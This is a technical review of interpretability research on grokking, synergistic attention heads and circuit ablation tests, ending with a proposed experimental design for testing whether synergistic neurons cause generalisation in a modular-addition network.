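Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined interventions on attention heads with measures of the complexity of a network's weights in *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers*. The first version of their paper studied 48-layer transformers on four operations modulo 97. They ran a network on two problems, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how far this raised the correct answer's logit above an alternative's. This is a form of causal mediation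 analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate components.

Restoring the heads with the largest effects consistently favoured the correct answer across 1,000 problems, while the effects of restoring random heads centred on zero. The heads had influence only at the position where the network gives its answer. About 40 of the 48 layers contributed almost nothing, so the network had in effect become shallow.

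To measure complexity, Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights to four levels, divided each weight matrix into four-by-four blocks, and estimated how short a description of the blocks could be. The estimate fell sharply when the network grokked, as did simpler measures, including the entropy of the same blocks. Complexity stayed high in a network trained on random labels, and shuffling a grokked network's weights raised its complexity almost to the starting level. The measure therefore depends on the weights' arrangement as well as their size.

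These two lines of evidence don't combine into one causal argument. The interventions show that certain heads influence the finished network's answers, whereas the complexity of the weights falls as test accuracy rises. No experiment changed complexity alone. To explain the fall, the researchers built a simplified model with an explicit penalty on complexity, but they describe its link to real transformers as a hypothesis.

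The revised version separates the rule from memorisation with a method similar to restricted loss. It averages a network's outputs over problems with the same answer, such as 90 + 10 and 50 + 50 modulo 97, which leaves only what those problems share. This shared component generalised long before the full network did, while the remainder memorised. The result is weaker evidence if half of the averaged problems are memorised training examples, because their correct answers could dominate the average even in a network that has learned no rule.

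### When generalising and failing sub-networks overlap

The grokking studies suggest that memorising and generalising parts are largely separate. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) found a different arrangement in BERT. They trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary pairs by checking whether the sentences share words, but this shortcut fails on trick pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". Here, generalising means judging trick pairs correctly, which is harder than judging new ordinary pairs. As in grokking, BERT's accuracy on trick pairs rose long after its accuracy on ordinary pairs had levelled off.

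Bhaskar and colleagues searched for sub-networks of attention heads and blocks of neurons whose answers matched the full model's. They mean-ablated all other components and left the weights unchanged. Twelve searches that each removed half of the components produced sub-networks within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on one type of trick sentence ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. When the searches removed 70% of the components, almost none of the sub-networks generalised at all.

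Nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every one of these sub-networks, whereas twelve random selections of 30% of the heads would share fewer than 0.0001 heads on average. This overlap is evidence against the view that generalising and non-generalising solutions occupy separate parts of the model, since the sub-networks should then have had little in common. Four of the nine heads attended to words that occur in both sentences, which is what the shortcut requires. The researchers call the nine heads the heuristic core.

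They then ablated core heads in the full model. The figures below are accuracies.

| Heads ablated | Ordinary sentences | Subject and object swapped | Clause after "if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
| Head 0 in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| That head and two others from the core | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Head 0 in layer 4 belongs to every sub-network that fails to generalise, yet ablating it lowered performance by 41.3 points on swapped sentences and only 0.4 points on ordinary ones, a specificity score of 0.99. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the core computes simple features, such as word overlap, and that other heads use these features to recognise when the shortcut fails. A part can therefore pass tests of necessity and specificity without containing the generalising solution, and only the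 test of sufficiency shows whether it does.

The claim that later heads build on the core has weaker support. The evidence given for it is that ablating three core heads together does more harm than the sum of their separate effects. On swapped sentences, the joint loss was only modestly larger, at 83.1 points compared with 75.8 for the separate losses combined. On sentences with "if", the joint loss was smaller, at 12.9 points compared with 21.1.

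The trick sentences also have a weakness as a measure. The correct answer is always that the second sentence does not follow, so any change that makes the model answer "no" more often will raise its score. This may be why one sub-network reached 50.2% on the sentences with "if", compared with 33.0% for the full model. But a general shift towards "no" would not explain why the same nine heads kept appearing. The main findings also held in two other early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though the researchers warn that much larger models may generalise differently.

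### Did these parts make the networks generalise?

The studies support different claims, and none fully establishes that a sub-network's formation caused generalisation.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity to generalisation | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for addition | Yes | Rule forms before test accuracy rises |
| Merrill and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Neurons grow just before grokking |
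| Doshi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in both directions | Weight decay shifts neurons towards the rule |
| Zheng and colleagues | Components determine the answer | Not tested separately | Not tested against memory | Components appear with grokking |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not clearly tested | Partly | Not tested against memory | Complexity falls with grokking |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Yes, for some core heads | No | Yes, for some core heads | Core is present before generalisation |

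The last column consists mostly of observations about timing. Nanda and colleagues did intervene in training by varying weight decay, and their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. But weight decay acts on every weight, so varying it does not isolate the effect of the rule's components.

The timing of changes in a sub-network can also be misleading. In the grokking tasks, the generalising sub-network became smaller and more dominant as accuracy rose. Bhaskar and colleagues found the reverse in BERT, where the smallest sub-network that could match the full model on trick sentences grew sharply as the model learned to handle them. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen cases and the circuit usually associated with grokking could occur independently in transformers combining two facts.

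*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports a more direct intervention. Training moved the weights mainly along a few directions. In all four operations tested, suppressing the part of each update outside those directions prevented the network from generalising, and the effect grew steadily with the amount suppressed. Artificially increasing a measure of curvature that accompanied grokking had no effect.

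That experiment concerned a property of the whole network's training. The equivalent for a sub-network would be to restrain the growth of particular neurons, such as the six or eight that took over in the experiments by Merrill and colleagues. They suspected that this growth caused the takeover but did not intervene on it. If restraining these neurons delayed generalisation more than restraining random neurons did, their growth would have a causal role. If other neurons grew in their place and the network generalised no later than usual, the original neurons would be only one of several sets that could produce generalisation.

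## Do synergistic attention heads drive generalisation in language models?

The grokking experiments used small networks, most of which had learned a single task. In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reported that much larger language models contain a "synergistic core" of attention heads in their middle layers. They disrupted these heads in some experiments and trained them in others, and concluded that the core is "a primary driver of model performance and generalisation". In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas called the core "causally necessary for capabilities that demand integration". Their paper, which shares an author with the first, adds no experiments on the core.

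### Finding the core

The method comes from a study of the human brain, with attention heads in place of brain regions. The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, from correcting "He go to school every day" to describing a city that floats in the sky, and had it write 100 tokens in response to each. They calculated each head's average synergy and redundancy from the lengths of the heads' outputs, as described earlier. They then ranked the heads by each value and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

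Four imaginary heads show how the last step works. A higher rank means a larger value.

| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Head A counts as the most synergistic, although its redundancy is more than twice its synergy. The score only compares heads within one model, so a quarter of the heads in any model will count as the most synergistic, even if every head has more redundancy than synergy.

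In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the average score per layer formed an inverted U, low in the early and late layers and high in between. DeepSeek V2 Lite is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons called experts. The researchers scored these experts instead of heads and found the same pattern. They also scored copies of Pythia-1B saved at different stages of training. The inverted U was absent at the start and formed gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

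Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, come closest to replicating the earlier paper, though they do not cite it. They applied nearly the same scoring to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models working on school maths problems and found the same inverted U. In Qwen3-8B, the synergistic heads were mainly in layers 11 to 23, with redundant heads in earlier and later layers. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a different measure and found redundancy among the first-layer heads of GPT-2 and BERT, which fits this pattern.

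The two studies of the core may disagree about easy tasks. Zhang and colleagues mapped the heads by how strongly they interacted, and found that synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together on easy science questions and separated only on hard ones. Yet Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found the core using mostly very easy prompts. Both results could be right, because a map of interactions can show a different pattern from an average per layer.

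Gradual trends could account for some of the redundancy. If the outputs of two heads both shrink as a response gets longer, the size of each output indicates the position in the text, so the pair looks redundant even if the heads do unrelated work. Riedl and Rosas recommend checking for such effects by shuffling blocks of the time series, but the original study does not describe such a check.

### Damaging the core

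In four models, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues deactivated more and more heads or experts, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the results with five random orders. They measured how far the model's predictions moved at each token:

divergence = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the intact model gives to token x, q(x) is the probability after ablation, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Both versions read the text that the intact model had written, so an early difference could not lead to further ones. In all four models, ablating heads or experts in order of synergy changed the predictions more than ablating them in random order.

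Ablation can change a model's predictions without making them worse. Suppose the intact model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each, and the ablated model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.74 bits, even though either word would fit. The researchers chose this measure because many of their prompts, such as a request for a poem about a desert, have no single correct answer. The divergence shows that the synergistic heads influence the output, but not that they improve it.

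A second experiment used problems that have correct answers. The researchers added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less when it was in a random quarter, and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

As with the redundant neurons discussed earlier, damage to redundant heads should have little effect whether or not the model relies on them, and the researchers expect this. A random quarter of the heads also includes some redundant ones, so the comparison with random heads has the same problem to a lesser degree.

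Adding noise to a head also differs from ablating it, because a noisy head still adds its output to the residual stream. Noise in a head's output weights disturbs that output in proportion to its norm, so adding noise to heads with larger outputs would do more damage regardless of what information they carried. Using control heads with similar output norms would rule out this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues ablated heads in three orders: most synergistic first, most redundant first and random. Ablating the most synergistic heads first did by far the most harm. They report a performance crash of "up to 400 percent" but do not name the measure, which cannot be accuracy because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%. The result is therefore evidence that ablating synergistic heads first does more harm, but it does not establish how much more.

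### Training half of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues find their training experiment more convincing than the ablations. It doesn't remove anything, so it avoids the problem of backups. They fine-tuned the finished model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training it further but updating only half of its heads: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half or a random half.

They did this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 data set. In reinforcement learning, it made eight attempts per step at problems from the MATH training set, over 5,000 steps. The training favoured attempts that earned higher rewards. They ran each condition five times. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two average accuracies divided by the typical spread between runs. The significance levels come from the researchers'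 chart.

| Halves compared | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Synergistic and random | About 1.4 (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Synergistic and redundant | About 5.0 (p < 0.001) | Not significant |
| Random and redundant | Not significant | Not significant |

An effect size of 5 can mean a small gain. If accuracy typically varies by 0.2 percentage points between runs, an effect size of 5 is a gain of 1 point.

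The advantage over the redundant half is statistically secure, but it could mean that redundant heads are unusually unproductive to train. The comparison with the random half is therefore more important, but the evidence for a difference there is much weaker. With five runs per condition, an effect size of 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test, which is above the 0.017 threshold required by a standard correction for three comparisons.

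The reported accuracies are also somewhat too high. For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers tested six saved versions of the model on MATH and reported the best score. If the six scores differed only by chance, the best would on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the true level. This inflates the scores in all three conditions, so it doesn't by itself explain the synergistic half's advantage. But it favours whichever condition's scores fluctuate most, and it hides any decline late in training. Choosing the version with a separate set of problems would have avoided this.

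The two experiments do not clearly establish a contrast between the two kinds of training. One found a significant difference and the other did not, but this does not show that their results differ significantly from each other, especially with five runs each. The experiments also used different training data, so any contrast may not come from the training method.

### Synergy or depth?

The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so all of these experiments also compare middle layers with outer ones. Neither Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues describe a control matched for layer. Amjad and colleagues had already shown in small classifiers that ranking neurons from different layers together can be misleading.

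Researchers have found differences between middle and outer layers without measuring synergy. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided models into five equal segments by depth and concentrated the training in chosen segments, with nearly the same number of trainable weights each time. It measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

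| Model | All segments | Best choice of middle segments | First segment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 28% | 37.5% | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 27% | 30% | 22% |
| OLMo2-32B | 29% | 32% | 25% |

Training the middle layers can therefore be more effective even without selecting heads by synergy. But this result also makes the supervised experiment harder to interpret. If depth explained everything, the synergistic half should have had an advantage in that experiment too. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest it had none because supervised fine-tuning mostly memorises, and a model can store memorised facts anywhere. In the OLMo2 models, however, supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy much more in some layers than in others. The studies leave the question open because they used different models and data, and one trained parts of layers across the model while the other trained whole segments.

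Reinforcement learning may also mainly affect the middle layers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-1.5B after training with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used. Activations had changed most around layer 12 and comparatively little in the early and late layers. The paper concludes that the training improved existing features and did not form new higher-order abstractions. If GRPO mainly works by adjusting middle layers, restricting it to heads in other layers would limit the gain, however synergistic those heads were.

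Depth could also explain the ablation results. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that middle-layer heads resemble one another less than early- and late-layer heads do. A head with no close counterpart is probably harder to replace.

The Pythia-1B results rule out the idea that the middle layers of any transformer would score as synergistic because of their depth. The results are still compatible with a depth explanation in which training makes the middle layers important and, for separate reasons, gives them a high synergy score.

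Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a layer-matched control to rule out depth as the explanation for why certain heads matter. Huang looked for heads in GPT-2 small that matter when the model has to continue a repeated list of four words, selected the five with the largest effects on half of the examples, and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third, compared with about 5% for other heads from the same layers.

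Four of these five heads were in the first two layers and the fifth was in the last, so outer layers can contain the heads that matter most for a task. This doesn't contradict the synergy studies, because they did not score GPT-2 small and copying a list may require little integration. It is also unclear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. Ablating them affected arithmetic too, and the difference in effect between the tasks was not significant in the original experiment (p = 0.078) or in a larger repeat (p = 0.274).

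If the core includes nearly every head in the middle layers, a layer-matched version of the synergy experiments would have few control heads there. Splitting each layer into its more and less synergistic halves would avoid this.

### Did the experiments measure generalisation?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treat mathematical reasoning as a proxy for generalisation. A model that solves an unfamiliar problem has generalised, but damage can also lower its score by impairing its comprehension of the question, its tracking of intermediate steps or its recall of formulas. The noise experiment had no control task that the model could do from memory, so it cannot show that the damage was specific to generalisation.

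The researchers propose a more specific test for the human brain. They predict that stimulating its synergistic core would impair someone's ability to transfer a learned rule to a new context, but not their ability to perform the learned task. The equivalent experiment would be far easier in a language model, but they did not report one.

The chart for the fine-tuning experiment labels supervised training "memorisation" and reinforcement learning "generalisation". These labels come from earlier work by Chu and colleagues, not from measurements of these runs. The paper compares accuracy on the MATH benchmark but does not report accuracy on the training problems. The gain could therefore reflect better learning of the training problems, better transfer to new ones or both.

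The model may have seen some of the benchmark before. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. They used MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and LiveMathBench, a more recent benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
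| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The Qwen model had evidently seen many of the older problems. Its score on MATH-500 rose even when the researchers rewarded it at random, and they attribute the rise mainly to memorised answers. They also found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from the model adapting to the prompt format.

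Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family, which may have memorised less. The model may also have genuinely improved. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards led to steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, whereas random rewards did not. Repeating the comparison of synergistic, redundant and random heads on problems like these would show whether the advantage remains when the model can't rely on memorised answers.

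Middle layers can also take part in recall. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with rewards unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to layers 18 to 20, which they describe as middle layers, and found no comparable effect in Llama. Blocks of neurons contributed more than attention heads, so the result doesn't directly concern the synergistic heads. Still, it means a gain from training the middle layers of a Qwen model is not, by itself, evidence of better generalisation.

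### Can a model do without its middle layers?

The idea that the middle layers contain an essential core seems to conflict with research on pruning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies, including *ShortGPT* by Men and colleagues, in which removing middle layers did not reduce performance much. They also cite opposing evidence, including findings that intermediate layers contain richer representations and matter for generalising to unfamiliar kinds of data.

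They propose that both can be true, because the pruning studies may have used tasks that require little integration. Riedl and Rosas develop this into a conjecture. Their example of a question that does require integration is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance is a reason to walk, but the car has to be there to be washed, so answering correctly requires combining the distance with the purpose of the trip. They expect the middle layers to seem unnecessary on most benchmarks but to be essential for questions like this.

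Work cited by Zhang and colleagues gives some support for this, since removing a whole layer made little difference to most tasks but harmed multi-step maths. The original ablation experiment is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because disabling the core greatly changed the model's predictions on prompts that included simple grammar corrections. Those changes may have been harmless, since the experiment measured divergence and not errors.

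The 60 prompts could be a first test, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list the six categories in order of increasing cognitive complexity. If they are right, ablating the core should do little harm on the simplest categories and much more on the complex ones. The paper reports ablation results for all prompts together. A fair test would also need to score errors, because open-ended prompts allow more harmless variation than grammar corrections.

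### Is the core causally necessary?

To justify a causal reading, Riedl and Rosas arrange evidence on a ladder: detecting synergy, locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it and predicting where it will appear. They place the experiment that compares damaging synergistic heads with damaging redundant ones on the third rung (causal role), and the reinforcement-learning experiment on the fourth (control).

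Both experiments are interventions, and they support a causal claim about the selected heads. Disrupting those heads does more harm than disrupting random ones. But "necessary for capabilities that demand integration" also implies that the heads matter less for other capabilities, and showing that would require a comparison with tasks that demand little integration. Neither experiment controlled synergy itself. The researchers chose which heads to disturb or train, and those heads also differed from the rest in depth and perhaps in output length.

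Riedl and Rosas give stricter advice elsewhere in the same paper. They warn that synergy in recorded activity is not the same as synergy under intervention, and that joint behaviour among several units does not prove that a joint mechanism produces it. For causal claims, they recommend randomising a factor thought to affect synergy.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) measures synergy by intervention. It mean-ablated combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 and calculated synergy from the resulting changes in the margin between the right and wrong names. Synergy was strongest between induction heads and heads that suppress the repeated name (synergy 0.383, redundancy 0.003). Three other heads had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

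That experiment measures synergy for a specific behaviour, and heads score highly only if ablating them together has an effect that ablating them separately does not predict. A high score in the synergistic core does not imply such an effect, because it comes from recordings of an undisturbed model.

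## Which tests together would establish causal responsibility?

The experiments on the synergistic core had neither a closely matched control nor a comparison task. Li and Subramani included both in their study of circuits. They selected each circuit using 1,000 examples of a task, then measured the effect of ablating it on 200 others. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is ablated instead of a matched control, divided by the intact model's accuracy. They did not match the control for depth, and most of the circuits' components were in later layers, so depth could still explain part of the difference.

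Their circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to a task than circuits of whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, but they varied widely between examples of the same task. Under one selection method, typically only about 4% of the neurons selected for a single example were also selected for at least half of the task's examples, compared with about 89% of the heads and blocks.

Li and Subramani ablated only the heads and blocks that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this reduced accuracy on the task no more than on unrelated tasks, so excluding the shared components did not isolate what was specific to the task. The exception was addition, where the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

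Components that recur across examples may also reflect the format of the examples more than the answers. Li and Subramani studied features, which are patterns of activation extracted by a separate network, in one model. Ablating the features that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%, whereas ablating each sentence's own most important features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template. A synergy score calculated without labels could also pick out components that encode a template.

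Low specificity to a task isn't necessarily evidence against a sub-network's role in generalisation. Li and Subramani suggest that reusing the same components for many tasks may help a model generalise.

### Statistical tests against random sub-networks

A single control set might be unusually important or unimportant by chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares circuits with many random circuits. It also introduces stricter tests that an ideal circuit would pass.

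| Property | Strict test | Looser test |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit and the full model each score higher on about half of the inputs | The circuit imitates the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do |
| Necessity | With the circuit ablated, the score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score | Ablating the circuit changes the model more than ablating at least 90% of random circuits does |
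| Minimality | Every connection matters more than at least 90% of useless ones | – |

Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits for each looser test. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of them before we can conclude, at the usual 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of random circuits. The minimality test needs examples of useless connections, which nobody can identify in advance. They therefore added a random path to the circuit, assumed the path was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the path's connections.

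Two of the six circuits tested came from compiled transformers, and both passed all three strict tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the necessity and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test.

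The circuits did better on the looser tests. The IOI and year circuits imitated the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But both were larger than necessary. Removing about half of the connections in the year circuit did not change how well it imitated the model.

A circuit passes the strict tests of sufficiency and necessity when they find no discrepancy, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real discrepancy. The sufficiency test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that did far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

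The comparison also depends on where the random circuits come from. Ablating each of the four circuits from ordinary transformers did more harm than ablating random circuits from its complement. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit under test, ablating the documentation circuit no longer did clearly more harm than ablating random ones. Oddly, when the replacement values came from similar inputs, ablating the entire model changed its behaviour less than ablating the circuit alone on the IOI and year tasks. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

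Random control circuits also have to be the same size as the discovered circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the conclusions supported by equally defensible analyses. With circuits of all sizes pooled, conclusions disagreed in 73% of comparisons for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. At a fixed size, the order reversed, with 27% disagreement for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. The pooled result was misleading because random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touch every component in the model, so they always lead to the same conclusion.

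### Several sub-networks can each be enough

More than one sub-network may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search for every sub-network that worked. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 sub-networks that could each do the task perfectly alone. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers contained 3,209. Some of these may be others with useless connections added, so the counts probably overstate the number of real alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

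In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform the IOI task with all the others set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set, and found sets that barely overlap.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the set alone | 100% | 100% |
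| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sets have only 96 connections in common. Guessing between the two names would give 50% accuracy, so by the usual standards each set is both sufficient and necessary. The complement of the first set still contains all but 96 of the second set's connections. Either those 96 are crucial, or the other connections in the complement interfere with the second set. The search also favoured sets whose complements fail, so the complements' low accuracy results partly from how Chen and colleagues chose the sets.

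Circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed even between searches that used equally common tokens, but those found with rare tokens worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. An ordinary search may therefore keep finding similar connections, while a search that penalises overlap can find others that also work.

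Suppose a network has 100 neurons that contribute equally to the rule, and any 40 of them are enough for perfect test accuracy. About 10^28 sets of 40 are then sufficient, but none is necessary, because ablating any 40 leaves 60. Although every neuron in such a set helps the network generalise, it would be wrong to call the set "the generalising sub-network", a phrase that would better fit all 100 neurons.

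The number of sufficient sets also depends on how much loss of performance a researcher will accept. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied a simulation of the nerve cells that control walking in a fly. A published circuit kept three interneurons (cells that connect other nerve cells) along with the cells needed for input and output. Replacing one of the three with a particular fourth cell increased the average loss in the walking rhythm from 0.017 to 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.05, the published circuit was the only sufficient circuit of its size that they found, but with a limit of 0.10, at least three circuits of about that size were sufficient.

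Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more for the claim that synergistic neurons are responsible for generalisation, because many other sets of neurons might do equally well. A test of that claim has to compare the synergistic set with those alternatives.

### A full test on modular addition

No study of synergistic neurons appears to have made all of these comparisons, but they would be feasible in a small network that adds modulo 97. It could follow the design of Doshi and colleagues, with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, half of the addition table for training, and random labels on 35% of the training pairs, so that researchers can damage the network's memorised labels and its learned rule separately. With a single hidden layer, all the hidden neurons have the same depth, and no later hidden neurons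 can compensate for an ablation.

The first step is to divide the 9,409 pairs of numbers.

| Pairs | Approximate number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training, correct labels | 3,060 | Training, and refitting the output weights |
| Training, wrong labels | 1,650 | Training, and measuring memory |
| Unseen, for selection | 2,350 | Choosing neurons, controls and replacement values |
| Unseen, for the final test | 2,350 | Measuring generalisation |

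Pairs such as 90 + 10 and 10 + 90 should be on the same side of each split of the data, because a network that has memorised one may answer the other by swapping the numbers.

Next, the researchers calculate the synergy score on the selection pairs and choose, say, 40 neurons. They should fix this number in advance, since trying many sizes and reporting the best would favour the synergistic set. They should also check that the choice is stable by repeating it on random subsets of the selection pairs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for image classifiers that keeps a component only if its probability of selection is high enough. Across 40 runs with different random seeds, pairs of circuits for the same class of image overlapped by 97% on average. Such stability shows that a selection is reproducible, but not that the selected components matter.

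The synergistic set then needs several comparisons.

| Comparison | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 100 random sets of 40 neurons, matched for weights and activity | To check whether any 40 equally strong neurons would do |
| The 40 neurons with the most individual information about the answer | To check whether synergy does better than plain mutual information |
| The 40 neurons with the most periodic weights | To check that the tests can detect neurons already linked to the rule |
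| The other 460 neurons (the complement) | To check what the network can do without the synergistic set |

The researchers can build a matched random set by replacing each synergistic neuron with another whose activation varies about as much and whose outgoing weights have a similar norm (overall size). Otherwise, the synergistic set might do more damage simply because its neurons influence the output more. The information scores also need a bias correction, because the selection pairs include only about 24 examples of each possible answer.

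The periodic neurons serve as a positive control, a case where the tests ought to find an effect. Makou and colleagues used a positive control to check their finding that circuits for rare and common tokens worked alike. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the text after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations showed that the two abilities relied on different components, and their method detected the difference.

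### Measuring the damage

The researchers now ablate the synergistic neurons and measure accuracy on the final test pairs and on the training pairs with wrong labels. On the wrongly labelled pairs, an answer counts as correct if it matches the wrong label the network memorised. Each measurement gives a necessity score. The figures below are invented and describe a network that starts at 100% accuracy on both sets.

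| | Unseen pairs | Memorised wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the matched controls ablated | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the synergistic set ablated | 40% | 65% |
| Necessity | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Ablating the synergistic neurons causes a loss of 35 points on the memorised labels, but ablating 40 other neurons causes a loss of 30, so memory in this network is fragile in general. Without the controls, the 35-point loss might suggest that the synergistic neurons are important for memory as well. This is a realistic concern, since Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels were more easily damaged by random ablation.

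To test sufficiency, the researchers instead ablate the neurons outside each set and compare how well the synergistic set and the control sets work alone. Forty neurons may be too few even if all of them contribute to the rule, because the unwanted parts of their signals cancel only in large groups. The researchers should repeat the test with 80 and 160 neurons, using new controls of the same size each time.

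Researchers should run each comparison with zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, since the replacement value can itself cause damage. If the synergistic set stands out under only one method, the result may be due to that method.

If ablating the set does little harm, other neurons may be performing the same function. In the method from Gong and colleagues, researchers ablate each remaining neuron with and without the synergistic set in place and look for neurons whose effect is larger when the set is ablated. For 460 candidates, this takes 922 runs through the selection pairs, two for each candidate and two for reference. The researchers then ablate the synergistic set together with these likely backups and measure the damage on the final test pairs. For a fair comparison, they should also search for each control's backups and ablate the same number of them.

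This search can still miss a backup that has its own copy, because ablating either one leaves the other working. Ablating similar neurons together would reduce this risk. In this network, the natural groups to try are neurons with the same frequency.

Ablating the synergistic neurons could lower accuracy because information is lost or because the output weights no longer suit the remaining neurons. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers keep the neurons ablated and retrain only the output weights, using the correctly labelled training pairs. If accuracy on unseen pairs rises from 40% to 98%, the remaining neurons still contained nearly all the information needed to generalise. The researchers should also train output weights in the same way on a hidden layer with random weights. If that network also generalised, the recovered accuracy would be little evidence about the trained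 neurons.

### Blocking the neurons during training

Everything so far concerns the finished network. To find out whether the synergistic neurons helped it learn to generalise, the researchers have to intervene during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) does this by holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training to isolate how parts of a circuit form, whereas earlier work had examined only saved copies of the network.

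For modular addition, researchers could train the network once and identify the neurons that become synergistic. They would then train it again with the same starting weights and order of examples, but hold those neurons at zero from just before their synergy rises. In other runs, they would do the same to matched control neurons. In each run, they would record when the network memorises its training examples and when it generalises.

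The network may well generalise in every run, so the researchers should measure how much blocking the group delays generalisation. They should also track synergy among the remaining neurons, in case a new group takes over. If blocking the original group slows memorisation just as much as generalisation, the group helps learning as a whole rather than generalisation specifically.

Even a long delay that affects only generalisation would not show that synergy itself matters. Showing this would require an experiment like the one Leavitt and Morcos ran on class selectivity.

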